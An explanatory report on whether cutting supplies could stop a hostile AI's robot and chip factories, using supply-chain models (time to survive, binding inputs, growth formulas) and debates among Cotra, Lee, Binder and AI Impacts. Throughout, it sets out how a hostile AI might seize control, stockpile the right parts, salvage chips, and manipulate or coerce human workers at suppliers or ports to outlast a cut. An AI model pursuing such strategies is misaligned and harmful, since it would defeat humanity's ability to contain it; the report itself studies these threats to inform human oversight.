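# How long cutting supplies would take to stop machine production, and whether an AI could stockpile first

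## What happens to a factory when its supplies are cut

Factories that build robots, drones and computers need steady deliveries of chips, motors, batteries and materials. Most of these come from other firms, which are run by people and often located in other countries. In one AI safety scenario, an AI system tries to seize control by building machines. As long as people run the mines, chip plants and ports upstream, they could refuse to supply the AI's factories. In this report, a "cut" is a deliberate stop to deliveries of one or more of a producer's inputs.

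A factory keeps producing for a while after its supplies are cut, because it holds stocks and more goods are already on their way when the order to stop goes out. People have only a limited reaction window, the time after the first sign of a hostile move in which cutting supplies can still stop it. If the factories can finish the machines the AI needs before the stocks run out, the cut has come too late.

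All of this assumes an AI that still needs people. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, defines an AI population as a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is completely self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died.

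Intelligence alone does not meet that test. Cotra gives the example of an AI that could run power plants through robots, in a world where people have reserved the work of building and repairing the plants for themselves. If those people died, the AI might not get robots into place quickly enough to save the grid. Current AI systems are far from meeting the test. In a 2026 conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agreed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the two differ by decades on when that number might reach zero.

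Cutting supplies also requires suppliers who are free to refuse, so an AI could depend on people who are unable to stop it. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep control while people still did key physical jobs, and that an AI could work towards self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing some people, perhaps in secret.

### One robot factory after a cut

A hypothetical factory makes 100 humanoid robots a day. It buys thousands of different parts, but this example covers only four: control chips, motors, battery packs, and the small position sensors that measure how far each joint has turned. One Monday morning, every outside supplier stops delivering.

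On Monday, production continues as normal because the factory has parts in stock. Each robot takes 20 sensors, so the factory uses 2,000 a day, and there are 14,000 in the warehouse. That gives it seven days of cover, which is the stock on hand divided by the amount used per day at today's rate. The warehouse also has 60 days of chips, 20 of motors and 10 of batteries. A week of cover is plausible for a real plant. Tesla's Shanghai factory reportedly had about a week's worth of components when it reopened during the city's COVID lockdown in April 2022, and it was building cars at half its earlier rate (Fortune, 2022).

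The line does not stop after seven days either, because more sensors are still arriving. These are pipeline stock, meaning goods that are already in transit, at distributors or inside half-finished products when a cut begins. Pipeline stock can be large. A container ship takes 20 to 40 days to cross the Pacific, and The Boston Globe's *A tumultuous wave of change is headed for the economy* explains that this is why American shoppers had felt little by the time departures from China had fallen by about a third in April 2025.

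In the early weeks of COVID-19, factories outside China used up goods already in transit, then the stock in their plants. Chinese factories began to shut around 25 January 2020. Pierre Haren, a software executive, and David Simchi-Levi, an engineer then at MIT, reasoned that goods take about 30 days to reach Europe or the United States by sea, so the last shipments would land in late February. DirectIndustry's *Coronavirus Could Impact the Global Supply Chain by Mid-March, says HBR* (2020) reports their forecast that the effect would peak in mid-March. Stock inside the plants would have covered roughly the three weeks between the last shipments and the peak. Press reports in the week of 16 March described widespread slowdowns and shutdowns, according to *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), published by Purdue University, which has an interest in the account because it now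 employs Simchi-Levi.

How much of the pipeline stock reaches the factory depends on who has to obey the order to cut supplies. An order that binds only manufacturers lets ships keep delivering and distributors keep selling. If it also binds carriers, ports and distributors, most of the pipeline stock never arrives. In the invented factory, the pipeline holds 14 days of sensors, so production stops after three weeks under the narrower order and after one week under the broader one.

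If the shipments already in transit do arrive, the factory fits its last sensor on day 21. Robots further down the line are still finished over the next few days, and the factory could go on assembling bodies without sensors. Carmakers did much the same in the semiconductor shortage that followed the pandemic, when they shipped incomplete vehicles, according to Purdue University. The incomplete robots couldn't work, but they would already contain the other parts and much of the labour. If somebody smuggled in a few crates of sensors, the factory could finish and ship hundreds of robots within days. Observers who saw only the robots leaving could wrongly conclude that the cut had failed altogether.

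The factory runs out of sensors on day 21 and stops production, though it still has enough chips for 69 more days, motors for 24 and batteries for 9. Sensors are the binding input, meaning the one that runs out first and so determines when production stops.

### Growth, output and the machines already built

Saying that a cut "stops the machines" can mean that growth stops, that output stops, or that machines already built stop working. These events may be months or years apart.

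A factory whose supplies were cut would probably stop growing before it stopped producing, because it could maintain its current output from stock. To go from 100 robots a day to 200, it needs more parts and a second production line, with its own machine tools, presses and test rigs. Such equipment has a long lead time (the time from ordering a part, machine or factory to having it in use), and firms have little reason to keep spare production lines in storage. Lead times also lengthen when many buyers want the same thing. *Automobilių gamintojams*, from the Lithuanian outlet tv3.lt, cites the consultancy Berylls as saying that the usual delivery time for DDR4, an older type of memory chip, rose from about 8 weeks to 29 as chipmakers turned capacity over to AI data centres.

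Output stops when the binding input runs out, on day 21 in the example. By then the factory has made another 2,100 robots.

Those robots, and all the earlier ones, keep working until they break down or lose their power supply. The AI can keep some of them running longer by taking working parts from others. In the conversation with Cotra and Lee, Lee worries that present humanoid robots may work for only a week before a motor in the elbow grinds down. Robots like that would stop working soon after their factory did, whereas durable machines might run for years.

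For computers, the three events need not come in this order. If chip plants stop, the chips in data centres keep running, and the number of AI copies on them could still rise for a time. Cotra points out that AI systems could distil themselves into smaller models, or make their code more efficient in other ways, so that more copies fit on the same hardware.

Whether people need only to stop production or also to stop the existing machines depends on whether the AI already has enough robots for its purpose. If it has ten thousand and needs a million, stopping production may be enough. If it needs only the ten thousand, shutting the factory achieves little on its own, and people have to wait for the existing machines to fail or find another way to disable them.

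### Time to survive and time to recover

Firms also worry about how long production would last without supplies, for more ordinary reasons such as fires, floods and bankrupt suppliers. The most useful terms come from a three-year project at Ford, described in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015). The method removes one supplier site at a time from a computer model of Ford's supply chain and calculates what Ford would lose. It doesn't consider how likely a disruption is, which nobody can estimate well for rare events.

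Time to survive is how long a producer can maintain output after losing a source of supply. Time to recover is how long it takes to restore or replace that source. The trade publication Supply Chain Digest stresses that the damaged site does not have to reopen, so if another plant can make up the volume by adding a second shift within a few weeks, the time to recover is those few weeks.

Output halts only if the time to survive is shorter than the time to recover, and the halt then lasts for the difference. This follows from the simplest version of the model in Simchi-Levi and colleagues. Let *d* be the number of units that the producer needs to make per day, *s* the number it can supply from stock, and TTR the time to recover in days. With no other source of supply,

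lost output = *d* × TTR − *s*

whenever that number is positive, and zero otherwise. Stock of *s* lasts *s*/*d* days, which is the time to survive, TTS. Substituting gives

lost output = *d* × (TTR − TTS).

The robot factory's time to survive is 21 days. If it needs 90 days to find another maker of sensors, it stands idle for 69 days and makes 6,900 fewer robots. It loses no production if it can find one in two weeks.

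The model rests on some generous assumptions: demand stays constant, processing time is negligible compared with the length of the disruption, and the firm allocates its remaining stock optimally. A firm that responded less well would stop production sooner.

Many cuts would also be partial. If one supplier ignored the order and kept delivering a third of the sensors, the stock in the warehouse and pipeline would drain at two thirds of the normal rate and last 31.5 days instead of 21. The factory would then run at a third of its former output instead of closing.

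At Ford the time to survive varied enormously from one supplier to the next. For many suppliers Simchi-Levi and colleagues found a value below one week, while a few had more than 50 weeks. Simchi-Levi regarded the long ones as waste. A time to survive of 60 weeks is far beyond what companies need, he told Supply Chain Dive, another trade publication, and is a chance to trim inventory. Commercial pressure thus works in favour of a cut, since it pushes stocks down wherever managers notice that they are high. (The same article gives his rule for a resilient supply chain, which is that the time to survive should exceed the time to recover at every facility.)

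How long a factory can keep running also varies between firms, even when they lose the same part. In October 2025 China blocked exports by Nexperia, a Dutch-based maker of basic chips for functions such as windscreen wipers and windows. The Spokesman-Review's *Global carmakers brace for production cuts on chip shortage* says Honda had shut its plant in Mexico and halved output in Canada, while Volkswagen had enough components to run its German plants for the coming week and Toyota reported little effect. Sims's *Honda briefly shut downs factories as Nexperia chip feud isn't over yet* describes further stoppages that Honda planned in Japan and China for late December and early January, probably because of the same dispute.

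Recovering from a supply interruption can take much longer than the interruption itself. Working with the parts maker Denso, Simchi-Levi found that a ten-day interruption at a semiconductor wafer plant could take six to twelve months to recover from, according to Purdue University. In late 2025, two fires at a plant in Oswego, New York, owned by Ford's aluminium supplier Novelis, forced Ford to cut production of trucks and SUVs. Ford's chief executive did not say that the company had "fully recovered" until September 2026. In the meantime, Ford spent an estimated $1.5 billion to $2 billion on aluminium from overseas, according to ABC Money's *Ford F-150 supplier disruption hits Q3 wholesale numbers* (2026).

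These cases are accidents and trade disputes, and recovery would mean something different if people cut off a hostile AI. After a fire, everyone involved wants the supplier back at work. In a cut like this, the supplier would still be able to produce, but people would stop it from selling to the AI. The AI's recovery time would be the time it needs to find a seller willing to defy the cut, redesign the robot around another part, or build its own plant. The cut could also end because people give up. Finding a seller might take days, but building a plant for an advanced component could take longer than any stock would last. If none of these things happens, production would stay halted indefinitely.

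### What growth does to a stockpile

Days of cover measure how long a stock would last at today's rate of use. An AI trying to build up machines quickly would be expanding its factories, so a six-month supply at today's rate would run out in less than six months.

The physicist Albert Bartlett worked out the mathematics for oil and coal. Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, starts from a rate of use that grows by a constant proportion. If the factory uses *u* units a day at the moment of the cut and its use grows at a continuous rate *g*, then after *t* days it is using *u*e^(*gt*) units a day. Adding up all the use between the cut and day *T* gives

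total use = (*u*/*g*) × (e^(*gT*) − 1).

The stock runs out when total use equals the stock. A stock of *D* days at today's rate contains *uD* units, so

*uD* = (*u*/*g*) × (e^(*gT*) − 1).

The *u* cancels. Multiplying by *g*, adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm leaves

*T* = ln(1 + *gD*) / *g*.

Suppose a factory doubles its output every six months and has six months of cover. Then *g* is ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116 per month, and *gD* is ln 2, or about 0.693. The stock lasts ln(1.693)/0.116, or about 4.6 months, instead of six.

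Growth makes a stock run out sooner, and the effect is greater for larger stocks. If production doubles every six months, the 21 days of sensors would last about 20 days, a 12-month stock would last 7.5 months, and a 24-month stock would last only 11.5 months. To keep running for a full year, the producer would need nearly 26 months of supplies at today's rate of use.

A growing factory runs out of parts sooner, but it builds the same number of robots from them. With six months of every part in stock, the robot factory can build about 18,000 robots. At a steady 100 a day, this takes the full six months. If the factory is growing, it finishes the same 18,000 in 4.6 months and is making 169 a day when it stops. Whoever imposed the cut would therefore face the same number of robots, but sooner.

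Growth might not continue after the cut. The formula assumes, as Bartlett states, that use grows steadily until the last unit is gone and then drops abruptly to zero. A broad cut would remove the machine tools for new production lines as well as the parts, so expansion would stall soon after. With output held flat, six months of cover lasts six months. The AI might also choose to ration. Bartlett notes that the equation holds for some negative growth rates too, and a factory that reduced its use at a continuous rate of 10% a month would stretch the same stock to about 9.2 months. If use shrank at a sixth a month or faster, the stock would in theory never run out, although output would soon become very small. A sensible range for six months of cover is therefore 4.6 months to nine or more, depending on whether the AI would rather have its robots early or keep producing a few for longer.

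### Why stock of the wrong part buys no time

The table shows the same invented factory with two different reserves. A reserve is stock held beyond what normal production needs, to outlast a cut. All figures are in days and assume constant production of 100 robots a day.

| Input | In the warehouse | In the pipeline | Runs out after | With 60 more days of chips, motors and batteries | With 60 more days of sensors |
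|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control chips | 60 | 30 | 90 | 150 | 90 |
| Motors | 20 | 25 | 45 | 105 | 45 |
| Battery packs | 10 | 20 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Position sensors | 7 | 14 | 21 | 21 | 81 |
| **Output stops after** | | | **21** | **21** | **30** |

The first reserve, two extra months of each expensive part, does not extend production at all, because the factory still runs out of sensors first. The second, 60 extra days of cheap sensors, extends production by only nine days, because the factory then runs out of batteries with 51 days of sensors left. To keep running for the 90 days its chips would last, the factory would have to add 69 days of sensors, 60 of batteries and 45 of motors. The fuller model in Simchi-Levi and colleagues applies the same rule at every stage of production, so the scarcest part of each item limits how much of that item can be made.

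Carmakers constantly lose production to missing parts. In autumn 2026, Stellantis lost output of its small Fiat Pandina because the engine's electronic control unit was missing one component, tv3.lt reported. The company also planned to halt two French plants from late October because it lacked long-range battery packs, according to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis, where are the batteries?* (2026). The second case is a slightly weaker example, since Stellantis could have built lower-specification models but preferred not to. A shortage stops production only as long as the producer insists on a product that needs the missing part, and an AI in a hurry might accept a worse robot.

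The missing part that stops production is often one that nobody was watching. At Ford, Simchi-Levi and colleagues found no correlation between how much the company spent at a supplier site and how much profit it would lose if the site shut down. Of the 4,534 sites, 2,773 could each have shut down without reducing production at the time of the analysis, but a shutdown at any one of 408 others would have reduced it greatly. Some of the largest potential losses came from cheap, standard parts, including a sensor that the purchasing staff had largely overlooked.

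An AI that wanted to outlast a cut would have to do better than Ford's purchasing staff. Perhaps it could if it had complete records, but the existing ones are patchy. Ford used about 130,000 different parts and had up to ten tiers of suppliers between itself and its raw materials, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that carmakers know far less about the lower tiers than about their direct suppliers. A reserve of every part on the factory's own purchasing list could still fail if the AI had to make some of those parts itself and lacked a chemical or a bearing that its former suppliers had bought for themselves. People planning a cut have the same incomplete records, and they may not know which part to withhold until somebody completes them.

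## The case that a cut would stop output within weeks or months

People who expect a cut to work quickly think that an AI would soon run short of something it had failed to store, and that mines, power plants and chip factories still need people to keep them running. Put in order, their argument has six steps:

1. A factory that makes robots, drones or computers needs thousands of different inputs, and running out of one can stop it. (Anyone with the parts list can check this.)
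2. The factory holds only days or weeks of some of them. (Stock records would show this, though an AI could change the answer by stockpiling.)
3. People control the supply of those inputs and would stop deliveries. (Ownership is a matter of record. Whether the owners would refuse is a prediction.)
4. The AI could not find another seller, redesign the product or make the part itself before its stock ran out. (Present lead times are a matter of fact, but how far a very capable AI could shorten them is a forecast.)
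5. People still do much of the repair work on the AI's machines and on the power plants that supply them. (Staffing and maintenance records would show how much.)
6. Output therefore stops within weeks or months, and the machines already built fail some time later. (This follows if the other claims hold.)

Simchi-Levi and colleagues' study of Ford supports the claims about inputs and stocks, at least for cars. Most of the dispute is about whether an AI could replace what it lost and how much work people would still be doing for it.

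### Repairs and scattered jobs

Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, bases his view largely on how slowly robots have spread. Six years before his 2026 debate with Cotra, he visited a university campus where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects that they took a lot of engineering to make reliable and a lot of labour to maintain, which kept profits low.

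Lee expects repairs to hold back humanoid robots too. He says a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. These figures are illustrations, and he gives no failure rates for real machines. If he is right, a cut in supplies would leave the AI with fewer working robots as well as less output.

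Lee also argues that even if robots come to do 99% of the work in mining, logging or replacing cables on telephone poles, people would still have to be on site for the rest. If the AI needs a material from one particular mine in Chile, there has to be a person at that mine. He guesses that an AI running such an economy would need tens of millions of people, though he said later in the conversation that he didn't know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions. Neither he nor Cotra has counted, but she would like someone to map every human and robot job in the production of AI and track how the human share changes.

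Cotra agrees that people are essential today. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that removing them from any major sector would cut its output by 100%. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but without people the machines would sit idle. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce anything at all in a sector by themselves. She thinks AI research may be close to adequacy, but that AI agents left alone with the work today would probably get stuck within weeks.

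### Tacit knowledge in chip plants

Running a factory depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, makes the same point about the processors that run AI systems. Engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

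Cotra replied that AI companies will already have trained their systems on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. These companies are straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their chips, and she expects heavy pressure to build more plants. She also argued that a sufficiently general AI could teach itself the work from textbooks and trial and error, doing the job badly at first and then improving.

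Lee wasn't sure that replacing the staff of a chip plant would be financially worthwhile. It would save their wages, but he doubted that the plant would run dramatically faster. He assumed that its routine tasks were mostly automated already, leaving jobs that take very specific knowledge, such as repairing a machine on the night shift. He also said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the incentive may be even weaker for the many components further upstream. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over those jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

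The two replies affect a cut differently. If companies train AI systems to run chip plants before any conflict, people lose that leverage in advance. Learning by trial and error after the cut would help the AI much less, because it would have to finish learning before its stock ran out. Lee had argued in the Understanding AI essay *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* that experiments regularly surprise even the smartest people, so progress often depends on "the time and resources required to gain real-world experience". He also noted that people can ask other AI models for help. Those models might, for instance, work out which part to withhold.

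Lost knowledge lengthens the time to recover, but it doesn't affect the time to survive or stop the computers already running. AI Impacts puts the life of an AI processor at about five to seven years, so a collapse within months seems unlikely unless something else fails first.

### A replacement the AI has never tested

The AI Impacts essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* considers a more extreme case than a supply cut, in which a transformative AI (TAI) kills everyone. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would do this, and who compared losing to such a system with everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts argues that the AI would probably doom itself as well, because it would have killed the people who run the power plants, replace broken parts and make its processors.

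An AI might think it could run the whole supply chain itself, but it couldn't be confident until it had tried. Good robot hands wouldn't guarantee success, because most people have capable hands and still couldn't maintain a power station without training. Rehearsing first would reduce the risk, but AI Impacts thinks people would detect a rehearsal much more easily than a hidden motive.

An AI preparing for a cut would have a similar problem, since it couldn't be sure its reserve was complete until deliveries stopped. How much this would deter it depends on its aims. The essay assumes the AI has long-term goals and allows that one without them might not care about dooming itself. An AI that needed its factories for only three months would also have less to worry about than one that needed them permanently.

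One reader of the essay objected that any AI able to kill everyone at once would already have made itself independent. Another suggested that the AI might find a much simpler way to make computers, keep some people alive to do the work, or spend years learning repairs in automated industry. A third complained that the essay misses obvious partial fixes because it never examines the problem from the AI's side. Most of these are only possibilities, but the one about automated industry is a serious problem for the essay. If companies hand their factories to AI for ordinary commercial reasons, the AI can practise running them openly without giving anyone cause for alarm.

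### Power and trade

The shortest estimates come from a comment on Byrnes (2025), *Foom & Doom 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong about superhuman AI arriving very suddenly. The commenter argued that an AI's robots and chips depend on the wider economy and would stop working within weeks or months without it. By the commenter's estimate, the power grid would fail within days and the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most, but it would need months or years to learn to survive without people.

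If both estimates were right, the AI would lose easily, but the evidence for the two-week estimate is poor. The commenter linked to two Reddit threads, one in a forum about surviving zombies, and the estimate is for a world with nobody left to run the grid. In a cut, people would still be running the grid for themselves, and they could disconnect the AI's factories much sooner than two weeks, unless those factories had their own power supply. The commenter accepted this limit when another participant described an AI with its own solar panels and robots to scavenge parts, and agreed that it could rebuild supply chains, "painfully and slowly".

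The commenter's point about trade is stronger. An AI that took over by force would disrupt the shipping, payments and contracts its factories rely on for parts. Suppliers might then fail to deliver even if no government ordered them to stop.

### The forecasts

In her January 2026 post, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

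The gap comes partly from a disagreement about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra leans towards thinking that their bodies are adequate and their software is poor, in which case better software could make thousands of existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks their hands and durability are also inadequate. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* takes a position closer to Lee's and criticises forecasts of fast progress in robotics for not specifying which problems AI would have to solve.

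They also have different numbers of robots in mind. Cotra talks about millions of bodies for an AI civilisation of reasonable size, while Lee talks about 100 million to a billion robots. If manufacturers built 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, a rate Cotra uses as an illustration, they would have built a million in total after about seven years, 100 million after about thirteen and a billion after nearly seventeen. Lee accepts that this kind of growth is predictable once it has started, but he doesn't think reliability is. He says Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99% of situations ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99%.

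Both forecasts are about when an AI could make everything it needed, so that cutting its supplies would no longer stop production. They don't cover how long production would last after an earlier cut. Even if Lee is right about the fifty years, an AI with a large reserve could still keep its factories open for a year.

People might not notice when that point arrives. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. A cut planned during that period would be as untested as the AI's replacements for those people.

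### People who help the AI

The argument for a quick stop assumes that the people the AI needs will refuse to work for it, but some might not refuse. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which a thousand unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them how to run a chip plant. Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He insisted it would take far more than a thousand people, and hoped they wouldn't put up with it.

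People might keep working for a hostile AI if the work looked like an ordinary job. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes AI-directed human labour as the first stage of very rapid industrial growth, before fully autonomous robot factories. By the time supplies were cut, many people could already be accustomed to taking instructions from an AI, and some might not know that it had turned hostile. Others might stay for the money or because of threats.

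An AI that needs tens of millions of people cannot easily bribe or frighten them all, and AI Impacts argues that winning over everyone worldwide with the relevant skills is much harder than persuading a chosen few. Cotra worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of defectors or coerced workers could be enough. An AI trying to outlast a cut might need fewer people than one trying to replace the whole economy, since they would only have to keep certain factories going until it had the machines it wanted.

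Helpers inside those factories would weaken the claims about repairs and tacit knowledge more than the claim about low stocks. A willing technician can fix a motor or explain a machine's settings, but can't assemble robots without sensors. To get more sensors, the AI would need helpers at a supplier, a port or a customs office.

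## The case that machines could outlast a cut

An AI that cannot get sensors from anyone could try to keep using the machines it already has while it learns to make sensors itself. Some people therefore expect a cut to delay a hostile AI without ending the threat. One argument for this view is that chips and solar panels last for years, and another is that factories run entirely by robots might double in number about once a year.

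### Living on salvage

In the discussion under Byrnes's post, another participant used a thought experiment to answer the claim that an AI's machines would fail within weeks or months. In it, everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and solar panel, the AI can start another copy of itself. The robots also repair each other and build more robots from scrap.

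The participant couldn't see what would break in weeks or months. Solar cells can work for 30 years. Graphics chips reportedly last for decades. AI Impacts gives a much shorter life of five to seven years, but an AI that couldn't replace its chips would keep them clean and run them cool. It could find usable chips in houses on every street and many more in data centres. Students have built crude remote-controlled robots for $20,000 that have no fingers but can vacuum and cook a meal. Some home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a good engineer could get round that with car batteries and wire.

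The chips would wear out eventually, so the AI would have to learn to make new ones. The participant thought the AI could use a much simpler process than today's best plants use, drawing each circuit with a beam of electrons. This process is so slow that the AI might need millions of machines, in warehouses covering square kilometres. No company would pay for that many machines, but an AI with no competitors and no deadline might still build them.

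Another participant suspected that each generation of improvised robots would be clumsier and less reliable than the last, while the original robots wore out from the work. If each robot builds, on average, less than one working replacement before it fails, the population shrinks. Nobody in the discussion had figures to show whether this would happen.

A cut would also leave the AI worse off than it is in the thought experiment, because people would still be alive to defend their houses and data centres. The AI could salvage only what it already controlled or managed to steal. It would have a deadline too, and two robots doubling in number every year would take 19 years to become a million. Salvage could plausibly keep an AI running for a long time, but to win a conflict it would probably need industry that grows much faster.

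### Two rough estimates of robot growth

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates how fast robots could multiply if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. It assumes the machines themselves are no better than today's.

Davidson and Hadshar start with American manufacturing in 2022, when the factories and equipment in use were worth about twice the year's production. If manufacturers had made only new factories and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think very capable AI managers could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and they settle on an estimate of a year or less.

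The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the usual pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But more robots also need more factories, and building factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers lower it to about one year.

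Davidson and Hadshar present all this as rough and put less weight on the second method. They are also slightly inconsistent, giving "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" for the real world at the end of the appendix. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

The first method is also weak because American manufacturers make a lot of food, medicine and furniture, which a robot factory can't use to expand. A better estimate has to account for what each industry needs from the others.

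### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, made such an estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and no other new technology. His series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the details and uses the 398 industries that the tables also list as products.

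An invented industry that makes only machines shows how the method works. To produce $1 worth of machines a year, it uses up 40 cents' worth as parts and needs 10 cents' worth to replace machines that wear out. That leaves 50 cents' worth for expansion. If the industry needs $1 of machines for every $1 of yearly output, it grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years.

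Binder does this for all the industries at once. Let *x* be the list of their yearly outputs. For each dollar of output, a table *A* gives the goods an industry uses up, *D* the replacements it needs for worn-out equipment, and *K* the buildings and machines it has to own. If people consume nothing and everything left over goes into expansion, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow together at the highest possible rate *g*. Von Neumann, the mathematician in the thought experiment, worked out how to find it. In Binder's solution, machinery makes up about 17% of output, compared with 1% in the American economy today, and construction makes up nearly 20%.

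Binder then replaces the workers in every industry with enough computing to do the thinking and enough robots, at $30,000 each, to do the physical work. One robot running around the clock replaces about four full-time employees. Having to build the computers and robots slows growth only a little, because they are a small part of what an industrial economy has to build.

Construction delays matter more. Suppose machines in the invented industry start work half a year after somebody makes them. The machines starting work today then date from a time when the industry was smaller by a factor of e^(−*g*/2), and the growth rate has to satisfy

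*g* × e^(*g*/2) = 0.5.

The solution is about 0.41, so the industry now doubles in 1.7 years instead of 1.4. Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since builders use materials gradually, an average delay of six months corresponds to a building that takes about a year to finish.

The table gives the results from *The AI Industrial Explosion* for plants that run around the clock but still stop for maintenance. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

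| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels cost twice as much | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

A hostile AI might not care about the last row. It might also do better than the other rows indicate, because the calculation uses methods designed around human workers and their wages. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets the automated economy adopt older methods that need more labour and less machinery, and drops offices and other things that only people need. His central estimate falls to between four and eight months. Delays matter more at that speed, and some have a physical minimum, such as the time concrete takes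 to set or the time a new chip plant needs before most of its chips work.

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the American economy as it is and uses energy production as the best single measure of its size. With plants running around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years if new equipment works immediately, or about four years with realistic delays, and the second doubling is faster.

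Binder also tests economy-wide salvage by letting the planner in his model demolish existing buildings and equipment and reuse what they contain. This saves a few months at most, because people still need most of those things and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories. An AI that didn't care about people could take the things they need, but the housing would still be of little use to it.

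### A reserve as a bridge

If an AI can run on its stocks while it builds new industries, its reserve only has to last until the machines can make the missing input themselves. In the Ford study's terms, the AI's time to survive has to exceed its time to recover.

Suppose the invented robot factory needs 18 months to build a working sensor plant. It has 42,000 sensors, including deliveries on their way, which is enough to make 100 robots a day for 21 days. To keep up that rate until the plant opens, it would need about 1.1 million sensors. At ten robots a day, it would need about 110,000. The sensors the new plant made before reaching full production would also help the stock last longer.

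Growth would greatly increase the stockpile an AI needs. By the earlier formula for a growing factory, doubling output every year would raise the number of sensors needed over the 18 months to about 1.9 million. If the sensor plant took three years, the AI would need ten years' supply at its original rate of use. So even with Binder's growth rates, an AI could not expand at full speed on a small reserve. It would have to store a great deal or limit production of whatever uses the missing part, perhaps while its other machines work on the new plant.

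The sensor plant needs supplies of its own. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lists what automated production would have to include. Robots need computer chips, chips need specialised plants, those plants need refined silicon and a range of machine tools, and everything needs energy. Cotra, in the conversation with Lee, starts earlier in the supply chain, with machines that mine quartz to make the silicon. The reserve has to cover every item the AI cannot yet make and last until the slowest of them is in production.

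Chips may well be the slowest part of production to expand. In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle to rapid growth, because the industry is very complex and takes so long to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He also doubted that chips would delay the transition from today's economy, but he hadn't investigated this in detail, and he allowed that his model might obscure the problem by including chips in a larger sector. Another reader thought production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to expand.

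Binder's answer is reasonable for an economy that can plan its chip plants years ahead. It helps much less if supplies are cut, because an AI with no chip plant would have to run on stored chips until it had built one. Chips might cost the automated economy very little and still be the input that limits its production.

### Growth without human help

Binder opens the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* with a simpler model, in which ordinary industry supplies machines and materials to a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if the sector receives 13% of American GDP, and in about twelve if it receives 0.1%. If deliveries stopped halfway, the sector in the model would keep growing at its own rate, because it can already make everything it needs. A real sector that could not make one essential part would stop once its stock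 of that part ran out.

The effect of a cut therefore depends on whether the automated sector is complete. Binder points out that the factories and machines needed for full automation don't exist yet and current AI systems are not close to AGI. He expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers once AGI arrives, and thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasts. An AI that turned hostile during those years would still depend on suppliers and builders who could refuse to help it.

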